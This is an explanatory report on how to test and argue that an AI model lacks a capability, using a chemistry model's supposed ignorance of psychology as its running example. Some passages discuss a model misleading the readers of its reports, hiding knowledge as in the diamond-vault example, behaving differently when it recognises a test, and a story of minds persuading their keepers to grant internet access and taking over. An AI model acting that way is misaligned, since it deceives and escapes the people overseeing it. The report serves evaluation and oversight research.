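A model that writes out its reasoning can work through more than the two or three steps it can take inside the network, so it can reach conclusions that its parameters do not encode. It can also run a program, search a database, or draw inferences from what a user provides. The model may therefore still be able to supply a fact that a tester has correctly concluded is not stored in it.

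Calderon and colleagues found very few facts that a model did not encode but could still give after reasoning. However, they deliberately chose arbitrary facts that nobody could guess from the preceding passage, such as the name of a band. Other knowledge follows from what a model already knows, and the clearest examples come from mathematics.

### Results that no training document contained

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, with no added software for searching through proofs, had disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than any grid allows. The result was new, but the proof relies on published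 ideas that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well and had not expected to matter for this problem.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a still more striking case. Roughly, it states that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard, even for someone who would accept a poor approximation. Experts had worked on it for years. When rumours of an AI proof spread in September 2026, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI released the proof on October 6, with a version that a computer can check. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards a proof, as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". (A code here is a way of writing data with built-in redundancy.)

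The model could not have recalled this proof, because nobody had found one before. It could not have recalled a consensus on whether the conjecture was true either, since many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted that it was. Its training data probably included much of the earlier work that the proof cites. Someone who searched those data for a proof would have found none, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not produce one.

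### How much reasoning a test allows

How much reasoning a test allows can decide the result, as it did for the smallest Qwen3 model on logic questions. Scientific American reports that AI systems failed badly at long contest proofs until 2025, when OpenAI gave a general-purpose reasoning model two 4.5-hour sessions to work on them.

The average result in the October 2026 release took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so they did not depend on an expert's coaching. The chemistry company's rewritten claim covers up to 20,000 words of reasoning, or about 27,000 tokens. By Leech,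 Fraser and Grietzer's estimate, the average mathematical result took roughly 40 to 700 times as many tokens.

The failures in that release are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, of which it counted 63% as full solutions. The other problems may have been too hard for the model or just needed more time. One of the most important results, which limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that the model used far more computation on it, so a standard attempt might well have failed.

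That result was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which states exactly where the remaining zeros lie. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at a dinner in November whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, then hearing the next morning that Levent Alpöge had obtained one using Anthropic's models. Different models produced the two results, so the second does not show what the October model could have done with more time, but it does show that a general claim about what AI models cannot derive can quickly go out of date.

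### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings it out

Developers teach models to reason at length partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it use existing ability more often. If the second view is right, tests the model failed before the training did not detect an ability it already had.

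Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, the share of problems solved within *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' successes. On one set of school mathematics problems, an original model solved 25 of the problems in under 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of these at least one answer had correct reasoning.

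Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning added no new reasoning, whereas training on a stronger model's worked solutions did. If they are right, a tester should search the original model as well as the trained one, because training can make rare solutions disappear.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the standard method might have this limit. It draws a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer by how far its reward exceeds the group's average:

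advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + a small constant)

If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward and advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers will contain no correct answer 99% of the time. Cai and colleagues worked around this by first training on a few worked solutions to problems near or beyond the model's limit. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while the standard method lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability may have come from the worked solutions, which a teacher supplied.

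Other researchers have found gains without a teacher. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved first attempts but not success within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, also raised success within 128 attempts on problems with up to 20 operations. They suggest that the study by Yue and colleagues found no expansion in what models could solve because it tested mathematics and coding that the models had already seen a great deal of.

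The evidence on combining skills is also mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles than they had trained on, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended models' ability to combine steps only if their earlier training included some examples of combining them.

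Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so an ability that appears after training may have been present before but rarely shown. Either way, tests run before reinforcement learning cannot show that the model lacks an ability afterwards. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new kind of story problem if that kind made up 1% of the original training data, but not if it was only 0.1%. These were toy problems, but they suggest that a chemistry company should not ignore a small share of material about people in the training data.

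### The same model with different tools

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and selects its input at each step. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one model passed from about 20% to 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the harness.

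In one experiment, researchers planted nine weaknesses in a piece of software. A model with only 1.2 billion parameters found all nine when it worked in a pipeline with handwritten search patterns, a prepared collection of exploits and a program that checked for crashes. Without those parts, the same model identified the right line of code for two weaknesses and could not use any of the nine to crash the software. Most of the knowledge was therefore in the parts people had built around the model.

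A harness can also help a model apply an ability it already has to a much larger task. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used a harness that keeps a long document in a file. The model writes programs that cut the document into pieces and send them to fresh copies of a model, so each copy gets a short, familiar problem. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the model without the harness improved less. Someone who gave the long task to the model alone might record a failure, even though the model could do every piece.

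A model can look up an answer it doesn't know, and a tool may contain information that its name doesn't suggest. For example, the company's reaction database might have a comments field that includes chemists' complaints about their colleagues.

### Whether the knowledge belongs to the model or the system

Calderon and colleagues define factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions without external tools, which suits a study of what parameters contain. Riegler and colleagues study what people can do with a model, and argue that a capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. Neither definition is wrong, but a regulator who confuses them can credit a small model with everything its pipeline found, or make the opposite mistake and trust a system because the model failed when tested without its scaffold.

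The chemistry company's staff will deal with the whole system, so a restriction claim meant to protect them has to cover it. The claim should list the tools and state who may change them, because a laboratory that adds a web browser has built a system the company never tested. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls a system and can foresee its behaviour should have the duty to assess it. They add that the roles in the EU's AI Act, such as provider and deployer, do not clearly cover someone who builds a harness around another company's model.

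A separate claim about the bare model is still useful. It tells the regulator what would remain if the laboratory took the tools away.

### How much can follow from a little data

Even without tools, a model receives data whenever someone uses it. *That Alien Message*, a story by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, explores how much a powerful reasoner could infer from very little data. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Humanity, much cleverer than in reality, receives about four million bits and then spends ten years analysing them before the next batch arrives. People gradually work out that the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space, then deduce the physics of that space. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People infer how the senders' minds work, persuade them to grant internet access, and take over their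 world.

Yudkowsky argues that real scientists fall far short of extracting everything their data contain. He claims that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The mathematical limits do allow large inferences from little data. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 ideal yes-or-no observations could single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses.

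The objection is that real observations may not distinguish between the hypotheses that matter. If two hypotheses give the data the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however long anyone thinks. For an apple falling near the Earth, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about a billionth or less, which no webcam could detect. A reasoner could think of general relativity after seeing webcam frames of the apple, but could hardly confirm it from them.

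The story allows for this. Yudkowsky writes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and claims only that general relativity would be one of the theories under consideration, perhaps not the leading one. The people in the story also work out the senders' psychology by watching them move and gesture, and later by talking to them, not from physics alone. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that any model can do this, but it shows why a model having seen very little about people is a weak reason to think it can work out very little about them.

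### What the chemistry model could work out about people

Suppose the company removes every document about psychology. The table lists what the model might still infer from the material that remains.

| Material | What the model could infer | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Units and procedures | People handle grams and litres, and "stir overnight" implies that they leave work at night | What they want or feel |
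| Drug dosages | Adults weigh around 70 kg, and some chemicals change mood and alertness | Which words would have similar effects |
| Safety warnings | People forget, get tired, misread labels and take shortcuts | How often, and which members of staff |
| Wording of prompts | A user is in a hurry, annoyed or unsure of the chemistry | Whether that user will accept a given explanation |

A model may work out more from papers that establish drug dosages than the company expects. Many of these papers compare the drug with an inactive pill, and patients who take the inactive pill often report feeling better. The model could infer that people's expectations affect what they report, which is useful to anyone who wants to mislead them.

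The model could not reach some conclusions by reasoning alone. Suppose the incident reports show that staff skip more safety checks at night, when they are tired and no supervisor is present. Both explain the records equally well, so the model could not tell which is responsible, however long it reasoned. It could tell with data from a single well-supervised night shift. The model also could not deduce arbitrary facts, such as the name psychologists give to an effect or what happened to a particular technician last year.

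Conversation weakens these limits because it brings in new observations. If the model words a warning in two ways and the user stops asking questions after one of them, it has in effect tested both wordings on the user. A test made up of single questions gives it no chance to do this, so the regulator should include long conversations and check whether the model keeps notes from one conversation to the next.

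The regulator should also repeat the company's 2,000 questions with different limits on reasoning, first for the bare model and then with its tools. Suppose the bare model scores 25% with 2,000 words of reasoning, 28% with 20,000 and 34% with 200,000. The company's claim of no more than 30% holds at its stated limit of 20,000 words, but not for a customer who allows 200,000. Because the score rose with each higher limit, there is also no reason to think that 34% is the most the model can achieve.

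## Arguing from the training data, the architecture and the model's size

No matter how many tests the company runs, a longer one might still elicit knowledge of psychology. The company could instead argue that the model had no way to acquire that knowledge. This argument relies on provenance evidence, which concerns what a model was trained on rather than how it behaves. In a few cases, the argument proves that the knowledge is absent.

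### A key that no model can know

Suppose a computer generates a secret key of 128 random bits after a model's training has ended. Let *K* be the key and *A* the model's output. Let *M* be everything that determines the output: the parameters, the prompt and the random choices the model makes when sampling. The mutual information *I*(*K*; *A*) measures how much seeing *A* reduces uncertainty about *K*. If nobody has put the key, or anything that depends on it, into the prompt, then:

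1. *K* is independent of *M*, so *I*(*K*; *M*) = 0.
2. The model computes *A* from *M* alone. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computing on *M* cannot add information about *K*, so *I*(*K*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*K*; *M*).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so *I*(*K*; *A*) = 0, which means that the output is independent of the key.
4. Whatever the model writes therefore matches the key with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

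With *N* guesses, the chance of success is at most *N* times the chance with one guess. A model that guessed a billion times a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of success.

As long as no prompt in *C* carries information about the key, the proof covers all of them, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. No finite number of failed questions could establish that. But the proof fails if a person chose the key, because people choose predictable passwords, or if the model can open a file that contains it.

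### Why psychology is different

Almost no subject that matters for safety is independent of the training data in this way. People wrote the chemistry company's manuals for other people, so even the pages that discuss only solvents reflect what readers notice and forget.

Suppose a model is trained on manuals that bear on whether readers are more likely to notice a warning at the top of a page or at the bottom. With invented numbers, writers put the warning at the top in 60% of manuals if the top works better, and in 40% if the bottom does. Finding it at the top in 18 of 30 manuals then multiplies the odds in favour of the top by (0.6/0.4)¹⁸ × (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 11. A model that started at even odds could end up 92% sure that the top works better. None of the manuals mentions attention, so a search of the training data for psychology would find nothing to remove, yet models can draw conclusions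 from evidence scattered in this way.

The data-processing inequality still applies, so the model cannot learn more about people than its data and prompts contain. But that limit is no longer zero, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

Even a strict date limit does not make later events independent of the training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires any text used to evaluate a model to be statistically independent of the text used to train it, and tries to ensure this with a cutoff date. But a newspaper from January 1931 continues stories from December 1930, so a model trained only on text from before 1931 could still predict part of it.

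### What the architecture and the alphabet can exclude

A model's design can also rule out an ability. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that cannot process audio because it accepts only text. However, someone could attach a program that transcribes speech, or type in the measurements of a sound wave as numbers. Whether GPT-2 could make sense of those numbers would depend on its training. Balesni and colleagues warn that as systems grow more autonomous, it becomes harder to argue that they lack the equipment for a task, because a system might acquire the equipment itself.

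Developers can sometimes exclude a subject by excluding the characters needed to write about it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, 2026) deleted every English letter and Arabic numeral from the training texts for the classical Chinese model discussed earlier, then confirmed with an automated scan that none remained. The model's perplexity was 28,129 on English text, compared with 229 on general prompts in classical Chinese.

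A looser rule can fail. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained short passages of French, and found they could elicit basic French ability from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this as a case of a model gaining knowledge that its training data seemed to lack. A computer can check for the letters of the alphabet, but psychology has no equivalent list of characters.

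### How much fits into a million parameters

A model also cannot store more information than its parameters can hold. A model with one million 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 million bits, and in practice models store much less.

In an earlier study, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. One of their models, with 1.06 million parameters, stored 3.75 to 4.02 million bits, depending on the precision of its parameters.

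The table shows what these figures imply for a model with exactly one million parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Total capacity in bits | Random 128-bit keys it could store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts seen 100 times) | 1 million | 7,800 |
| 2 (facts seen 1,000 times) | 2 million | 15,600 |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 3.6 million | 28,100 |
| 16 (absolute limit) | 16 million | 125,000 |

If a developer trains this model on a million random keys, it can store at most one in eight of them, and probably fewer than 3%. The calculation doesn't show which keys those are. Only the last row is a mathematical limit; a better training method might improve on the measured rates.

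Storage limits can therefore rule out that a model has stored a library's worth of facts, but they can rarely rule out that it knows about a particular subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 useful findings about people take 100 bits each. They would fill 5% of the million-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. A model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu's estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If the chemistry model is that large, its size is no evidence that it lacks knowledge of psychology. Storage limits also don't apply to what a model can work out when asked.

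Allen-Zhu's results give the company some support on rare facts. When useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. A few remarks about people among millions of pages of chemistry might be stored just as poorly. But putting a marker before the useful text, like a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. A standard heading in the company's manuals, such as "Safety notice", might have the same effect.

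### What filtering achieved in "Deep Ignorance"

Most developers start with general text and have to remove material on any subject they don't want the model to learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage.

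The researchers tested the models on four-option questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. In one version, the prompt included all four options. In the other, it included only the question, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answers. Guessing would score about 25% in both.

| Model | Options shown | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
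|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filter brought the score down to chance in one format and barely lowered the model's scores on general tests. In the other format, the filtered model's margin above chance was still more than half of the original model's. It may have retained some of the knowledge or found shortcuts. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the full set of questions. The researchers had dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may have remained. Either way, a score of 35% would exceed the 30% limit in the chemistry company's rewritten claim.

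The fine-tuning results are better evidence that the filter kept knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on a chosen subject. When they then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, the scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model.

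Filtering removed facts from the models, but not the ability to read a passage about biology and answer questions on it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. EleutherAI, which led the project, reports in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included them. If the chemistry model works the same way, a single web page about persuasion could supply much of what the company had removed.

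### Filtering single words, and the limits of filtering

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that one sentence about medicine would not remove a whole page from the training data. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and filtering became more effective as the models grew.

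A probe on these models' activations could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model's activations, although it had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model's activations may therefore indicate the subject of a text even when the model has very little knowledge of that subject.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model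 can produce insults without specialised knowledge. Flattering a supervisor is probably more like producing insults, so the chemistry company cannot assume that filtering would work as well for flattery as it did for biology.

### A filter is also a search

A filter has a detection probability and blind spots, like any other search. O'Brien and colleagues found that their list of terms caught about 98% of the documents it was supposed to catch. At that rate, about 20,000 out of a million such documents would get through.

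Even the 98% applies mainly to scientific papers, because the team took the terms from a collection of papers and tested the list on other papers from the same collection. One test also included web pages, but the team chose them from pages the list had already flagged, so they could not show what the list misses on the web. Nobody has measured how often the list would miss a forum post that describes the same technique in everyday words.

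Rathi and Radford also point out that filters select text about a subject, while developers need to remove text that improves the model's ability in it, which is only partly the same text. They found that a filter could still work well with a poor classifier if it removed more text than seemed necessary and the model was trained with enough computation. That remedy suits medicine, because most text is not about medicine. But a filter that removed all text that helps a model understand people might leave the chemistry company with little training data beyond its reaction database.

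### Models that are supposed to know nothing after a certain year

Historical models test the quality of training records, because any knowledge a model has of events after its cutoff must come from a mistake in those records or a good guess. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes twelve such models for forecasting, with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, designed so that a model's training data cannot include the outcome it is used to forecast.

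*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on texts from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as an age of steamships and railways. However, *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie correctly named the US president in 1936.

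Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and several other historical models about 1,744 events. To meet their strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and add accurate information. One version of TypewriterLM met this standard for only 6.2% of the events before the cutoff, so its 0.1% rate for events after 1913 does not show that almost none had leaked into the training data. If it recalled leaked events at the same 6.2% rate, the single later event it got right would suggest that about 16 of the 1,168 later events had leaked. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, and the true number could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

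Talkie is a better test because, after training to follow instructions, it met the standard for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. It met the standard for none of the later events. The question about the president shows that something had leaked, but a tester with only these results might have concluded that nothing had.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to errors in how they had used accurate library records. For a journal, the recorded date may be the year the series began, but their filter treated it as the date of each volume and so accepted volumes printed decades after 1913.

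Later training can introduce knowledge too. Developers often teach a model to hold a conversation using answers generated by a modern model, and those answers may contain modern ideas and vocabulary. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words all came from the historical source text or a short list of common words such as "the". The chemistry company would have to account for every later stage of training. If it started from a general-purpose model and trained it further on chemistry, it could infer very little about the model's knowledge from its own documents.

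Regulators often cannot check these details, because few developers publish their data. Even the stated cutoff dates may be wrong. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research which found that these dates often differ from when the models' knowledge actually stops.

### Combining the documents with the tests

Provenance evidence and behavioural tests can correct each other. Luo and colleagues' model answered questions it should not have been able to answer, which showed them that their filter had failed. They then went back to the documents and found out why. The table shows how a regulator might interpret possible results for a particular psychological fact.

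| Search of the documents | Tests of the model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Model fails | The model lacks the fact, or both searches missed it |
| Finds nothing | Model succeeds | The model inferred the fact, or the search missed a document |
| Finds the fact | Model fails | The model did not learn the fact, or cannot recall it |
| Finds the fact | Model succeeds | The model learned the fact from the documents |

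The first row supports absence most strongly if the two searches tend to fail for different reasons. They often do; a wrong date in a library catalogue, for example, is unrelated to the reversal curse. But some causes affect both searches. If nobody has thought of a concept, it will be missing from both the filter's list of terms and the testers' questions. A fact that appears once, in unusual words, is hard to find in the documents and hard for the model to recall.

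A filter and the test used to evaluate it can also miss the same knowledge if they draw on the same sources. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the filter's terms came from a collection that included papers used to write the test questions. The questions were therefore likely to cover the material that the filter was best at removing. A low score is good evidence that the filter removed that material, but weaker evidence that the model lacks related knowledge that the papers did not mention.

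After all the failed behavioural tests, the regulator in the running example was about 4% sure that the chemistry model had stored a particular psychological fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search of the training documents finds a source for 90% of the facts that the model has stored and 20% of the facts that it has not, because models do not learn everything they read. If the search finds no source for this fact, the regulator should multiply the odds by 0.10/0.80, which makes it about 0.5% sure.

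That calculation assumes that the two kinds of search fail independently. But if the model does have the fact, every behavioural test has missed it, so the fact is probably rare and oddly worded in the documents. Suppose the document search finds a source for only 60% of such facts. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.80, and the regulator should still be about 2% sure that the model has the fact, four times the first estimate. To find out which figure is closer, the company could ask someone outside the search team to hide reworded psychological statements in a copy of the documents, and count how many the team finds.

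## What standard of evidence a restriction claim should meet

The regulator now thinks there is a 0.5% to 2% chance that the chemistry model has stored one particular psychological fact. But the company's claim covers a whole subject, and the company is using that claim to argue that laboratories should supervise the model less. So the regulator has to decide how good the evidence for such a claim must be. Researchers disagree about whether tests can ever be good enough. The developers of the most capable models have already faced similar decisions.

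### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because after a failure there is no principled way to tell whether the testers elicited everything the model was capable of. In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers put new software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from its prompt.

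Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could nevertheless argue that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, in this case helping with cyberattacks:

1. Describe a specific risk, such as the model enabling someone with no hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice hacker could.
2. Choose test tasks that need the same skills, such as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string.
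3. Measure how well people at each skill level do these tasks without the model, and use the results to set a threshold.
4. Try to get the model over the threshold with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, until further effort brings little improvement.
5. Give independent reviewers a report on this work and transcripts of the test runs.

The developer tests the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The threshold should be low enough to allow for attackers who have better techniques than the testers. Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, such as testers having commercial reasons to choose tasks that the model does badly, or a government having better fine-tuning data than the testers. The template assumes, without evidence, that the testers have thought of every reason why a model might underperform.

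Marius Hobbhahn, one of Balesni's co-authors, takes a position between these two. Hobbhahn thinks nobody can guarantee what future elicitation techniques will bring out, but testers could make useful probabilistic forecasts. A team that has spent $1 million on elicitation could estimate what spending 10 or 100 times as much would achieve, allowing for progress in techniques. If the upper end of the forecast crossed a limit agreed in advance, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. This works only if ability grows fairly predictably with effort. The jump from 5% to 71% came from a single software change, and a forecast based on the earlier results might well have missed it.

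Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a practical standard, which is to search as hard as a motivated attacker would. The paper acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved somehow, and leaves open how much elicitation is enough. Companies can be vague about this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that promises to match attackers' resources, and asks for more detail on what resources the company assumes attackers have.

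Part of the disagreement disappears once a claim specifies who has access to the model and under what conditions. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish an upper limit on everything a model might ever do. But they accept that tests could in principle show whether people can misuse an existing model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Goemans and colleagues claim a limit only for particular users and a particular deployment. The remaining dispute is whether testers can show that they searched better than the relevant attackers could, and Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 fell short. They are also right that failing to elicit an ability is, on its own, weak evidence that the ability is absent. That evidence can become much stronger if testers measure how often their methods detect abilities known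 to be present, though the methods' blind spots still limit how strong it can be.

### What people could extract and what the model might do unprompted

In Redwood Research's essay on elicitation, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to bound the risk that a person will get something harmful out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to bound the risk that something in real use will trigger harmful behaviour that did not appear in the tests. In both, the developer tests a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents.

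A team of testers stands in for human users, and the developer can compare the team's labour and skill with those of the users. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger than the number of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than a lone terrorist. When someone publishes a better technique, the testers can use it too.

No such comparison is available for what the model might do unprompted. Testers have to use a stand-in model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could, and the real one may use abilities that no tester has discovered. The real model's behaviour may also depend on whether it can tell a test from real use. If it misleads readers in one report out of 10,000 and writes 1,000 reports a day, it will mislead them about once every ten days. A claim about unprompted behaviour therefore needs stricter evidence than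 a claim about what users can extract.

The chemistry company's claim is mainly about what the model does unprompted. Its staff are not trying to extract knowledge of psychology from it, so matching a motivated attacker's effort would not answer the regulator's question. The company could train a copy of the model as a pessimistic stand-in, rewarding it whenever a reader approves its report, whether or not the report is accurate. If readers catch as many errors in the copy's reports as in ordinary ones, that is good evidence that the original cannot mislead them either. If they catch fewer, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the copy to mislead readers in ways the original cannot.

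This experiment needs human readers. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) says the same of realistic manipulation tests in general. It also describes an indirect argument, in which a developer shows that the model lacks something manipulation requires, such as an understanding of what other people believe. The chemistry company argues this way when it infers from the model's ignorance of psychology that the model cannot mislead anyone. But a model could learn from experience that a certain wording gets reports approved, without representing anybody's beliefs, so the company also needs the direct test with human readers.

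### Assuming that the knowledge is in the hardest place to find

The Alignment Research Center set out a more demanding way to judge search methods in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may know about the theft when the people do not.

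Training the system to answer questions about the diamond, using cases in which people know the right answer, cannot ensure that it reports what it knows. A system that reports what a person watching the video would believe would give the same answers in all those cases. Its answers would differ only when the video misleads people.

The report looks for such failures using two roles. One person proposes a method, and the other describes a way the model could have turned out that would make the method fail. The second person only has to show that nothing has ruled out this outcome, not that it is likely. The first then has to change the method so that it works in that case too.

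A regulator can do the same with the chemistry model by assuming that its knowledge is in the form hardest to find. Suppose the model orders results so that readers check them less, as in the earlier example, but only in full-length reports. Questions, probes and a search of the documents could all miss this skill, and the flask task would miss it because its explanations are too short. But a tester could put errors in some of the model's reports and see whether readers miss more of them than when the same results appear in random order.

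The regulator could then imagine a model that reorders the results only when a report contains a safety violation. The tester would have to compare those reports separately, because an average over all reports could hide the effect. The regulator could keep imagining such cases indefinitely, so a rule that a method must work in every imaginable case would reject almost every absence claim, apart from claims like the one about the random key. Imagining these cases is more useful for finding blind spots, but the regulator still has to estimate how likely each one is.

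### What developers do when they cannot rule a capability out

In 2024, according to Balesni and colleagues, developers relied mainly on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds for dangerous abilities. This put the burden of proof on the claim that a dangerous ability was absent, much as veterinary authorities do with claims that a disease is absent.

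In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It could not rule out the need because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests. Anthropic later explained that it was no longer confident the model would not help people with basic scientific training develop weapons such as biological ones. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make the model's parameters harder to steal.

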